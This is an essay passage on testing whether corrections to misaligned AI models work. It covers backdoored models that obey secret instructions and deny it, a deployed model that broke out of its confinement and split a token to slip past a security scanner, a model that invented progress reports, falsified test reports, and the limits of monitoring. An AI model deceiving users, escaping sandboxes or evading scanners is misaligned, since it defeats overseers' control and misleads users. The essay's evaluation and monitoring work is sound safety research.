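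The column for the original copy is essential because further training can also erase the fault the developer is looking for. Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey secret instructions encoded in users' messages and to deny doing so when asked. The model obeyed about 81% of these instructions and admitted it less than 1% of the time. The researchers then gave it training meant to make models admit their errors, and the admission rate rose to 58.5%.

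The model now obeyed only about 8% of the secret instructions, so most of its admissions were false, although that result looked like a success for the honesty training. It also confessed in 27.7% of cases where the message contained no secret instruction. Honesty training was not necessary to remove the fault, since 500 examples of ordinary chat reduced obedience from 81.8% to about 8%.

The extra training also removed or weakened other planted faults. A model trained to flatter users did so in 22 of 25 replies before the extra training and in none after it. A planted false belief that a singer had won an Olympic medal was more durable, falling from 77% to 29% of answers. These faults may be unusually easy to erase, because the researchers added them with narrow fine-tuning and nothing in the later training reinforced them. The hidden faults that Hubinger and colleagues planted in 2024 survived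 several kinds of safety training. Nobody knows which of these results better describes faults that arise in ordinary training.

If the original assistant's rate also fell to 1% after training on 500 examples of customer code, a low rate in the corrected copy would be almost no evidence of whether the correction worked. The developer would then have to choose training data that leaves the original's fault in place.

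A harsher test trains the corrected model on examples of the fault itself. Almost any model will learn to misreport if trained to, so the developer needs to compare the result with a similar model that never had the fault. If that model needs 600 examples to reach a 12% misreporting rate and the corrected model needs only 40, the correction probably left much of the old fault in the weights. The developer should run this test on a copy of the corrected model and delete the copy afterward.

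### Watching the model after release

Some failures appear only in real use. In 2026 OpenAI let a limited group of staff use a new model that could work alone for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. It was told to post the results of one task only to an internal chat, but it followed conflicting instructions from the task's public website. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the software that confined it, then posted the results publicly. In another case it split a password-like token in two so that a security scanner would not recognise it.

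OpenAI's tests before release had not revealed this behaviour. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model further and added a monitor that reads the whole run, not just single actions, and can interrupt it. OpenAI then replayed a small set of the earlier situations with the new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the unwanted actions. It judged the missed ones to be minor. Several weeks after restoring access, it had seen no serious evasion. The company was judging its own work over a short period, but this is still good evidence that limited, supervised use can reveal faults that tests miss.

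Developers can also learn from users' reactions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes AI judges that search ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user's mood is getting worse, then look for something the model did wrong. The model was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules in conversations with these signs as in others. In one, it promised to work in the background, then invented progress reports while the user waited for hours.

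That method suits faults that users notice, at least vaguely. A user who believes a false test report has no reason to be upset until the software breaks, perhaps weeks later and in a different conversation. A script that compares every report with the test log is much better at catching this fault. Its record would be more complete than any police database, provided that the assistant can't alter the logs.

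Developers can calculate how rare a fault must be for monitoring to miss it. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues had a sample of about 700,000 real replies and assumed that their audit would detect any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times. A fault present in 0.003% of replies would appear about 20 times on average, so it would very rarely appear fewer than ten times. They found no new kind of misbehaviour above that rate. A fault just below it could still occur almost 30 times a day in a product that gives a million replies a day. The assumption about the audit is also optimistic, since a new kind of fault may be hard to recognise.

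The limit may get worse as models improve. OpenAI now monitors all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, but it acknowledges in the model's system card that Astra's "monitorability has decreased" compared with GPT-5.6 Sol.

Monitoring is useful only if someone will act on the results, so the developer should decide before release what would lead to withdrawal. Suppose the coding assistant handles 5,000 jobs with failed tests each day, and the developer forecasts false reports on 0.4% of them, or 20 a day. The developer might decide to withdraw the assistant after any day with 40 or more. If the forecast is right and false reports are independent, chance alone would trigger a withdrawal about once in 50 years. If the true rate rose to 1.2%, or 60 a day, the chance of reaching the threshold on the first day would be more than 99%. But one customer running the same broken job all day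 could produce 40 false reports, so the rule should also count how many customers the reports come from.

The plan also has to specify who can withdraw the model and what will replace it. Withdrawal is easier than in medicine, where nobody can undo an operation, because developers can restore a saved checkpoint. But the obvious replacement is the original assistant, which misreports 12% of failures. Unless the correction made the assistant worse, it might be better to keep the corrected copy and show users the test log beside every report.

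Withdrawing a model doesn't undo what it has already done. OpenAI quickly took down its model's public post, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own entries to the same competition. That did no harm, but leaking a password or deleting a database would.

### Failures that allow no second try

With both follow-up and monitoring, evaluators learn from failures after they have happened. Mews and colleagues could measure reoffending only because the men were free to reoffend. Evaluators can't learn this way in the situations that Carlsmith considers too dangerous to test, because after a loss of control there might be nobody left who could correct the mistake. He calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes".

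Carlsmith leaves open the possibility of being confident about such a model. He is sure a close friend would not kill him if given the chance, although the friend has never had one. Engineers landed people on the moon at the first attempt. A model needs to behave safely only in the dangerous situations it will actually meet. Good behaviour in one of them would be some evidence about the next, although each new kind of dangerous situation is again a first try.

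Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, an essay he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic, that current models' good behaviour carries over fairly well to situations unlike their training. This is somewhat encouraging, but he still regards the first safety-critical try as a serious problem. The comparison with a friend is also weaker for a model, because a cue as small as a requested layout can change what it does.

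This objection matters most for a correction meant to stop sabotage. To test one, a developer can start by giving the model small, reversible opportunities for sabotage, use the results to predict what it will do when slightly more is at stake, and check the prediction. A series of accurate predictions would be some evidence about the next step. But the developer would have only that evidence for the last step, an opportunity too dangerous to test, and so should also limit what the model can do.
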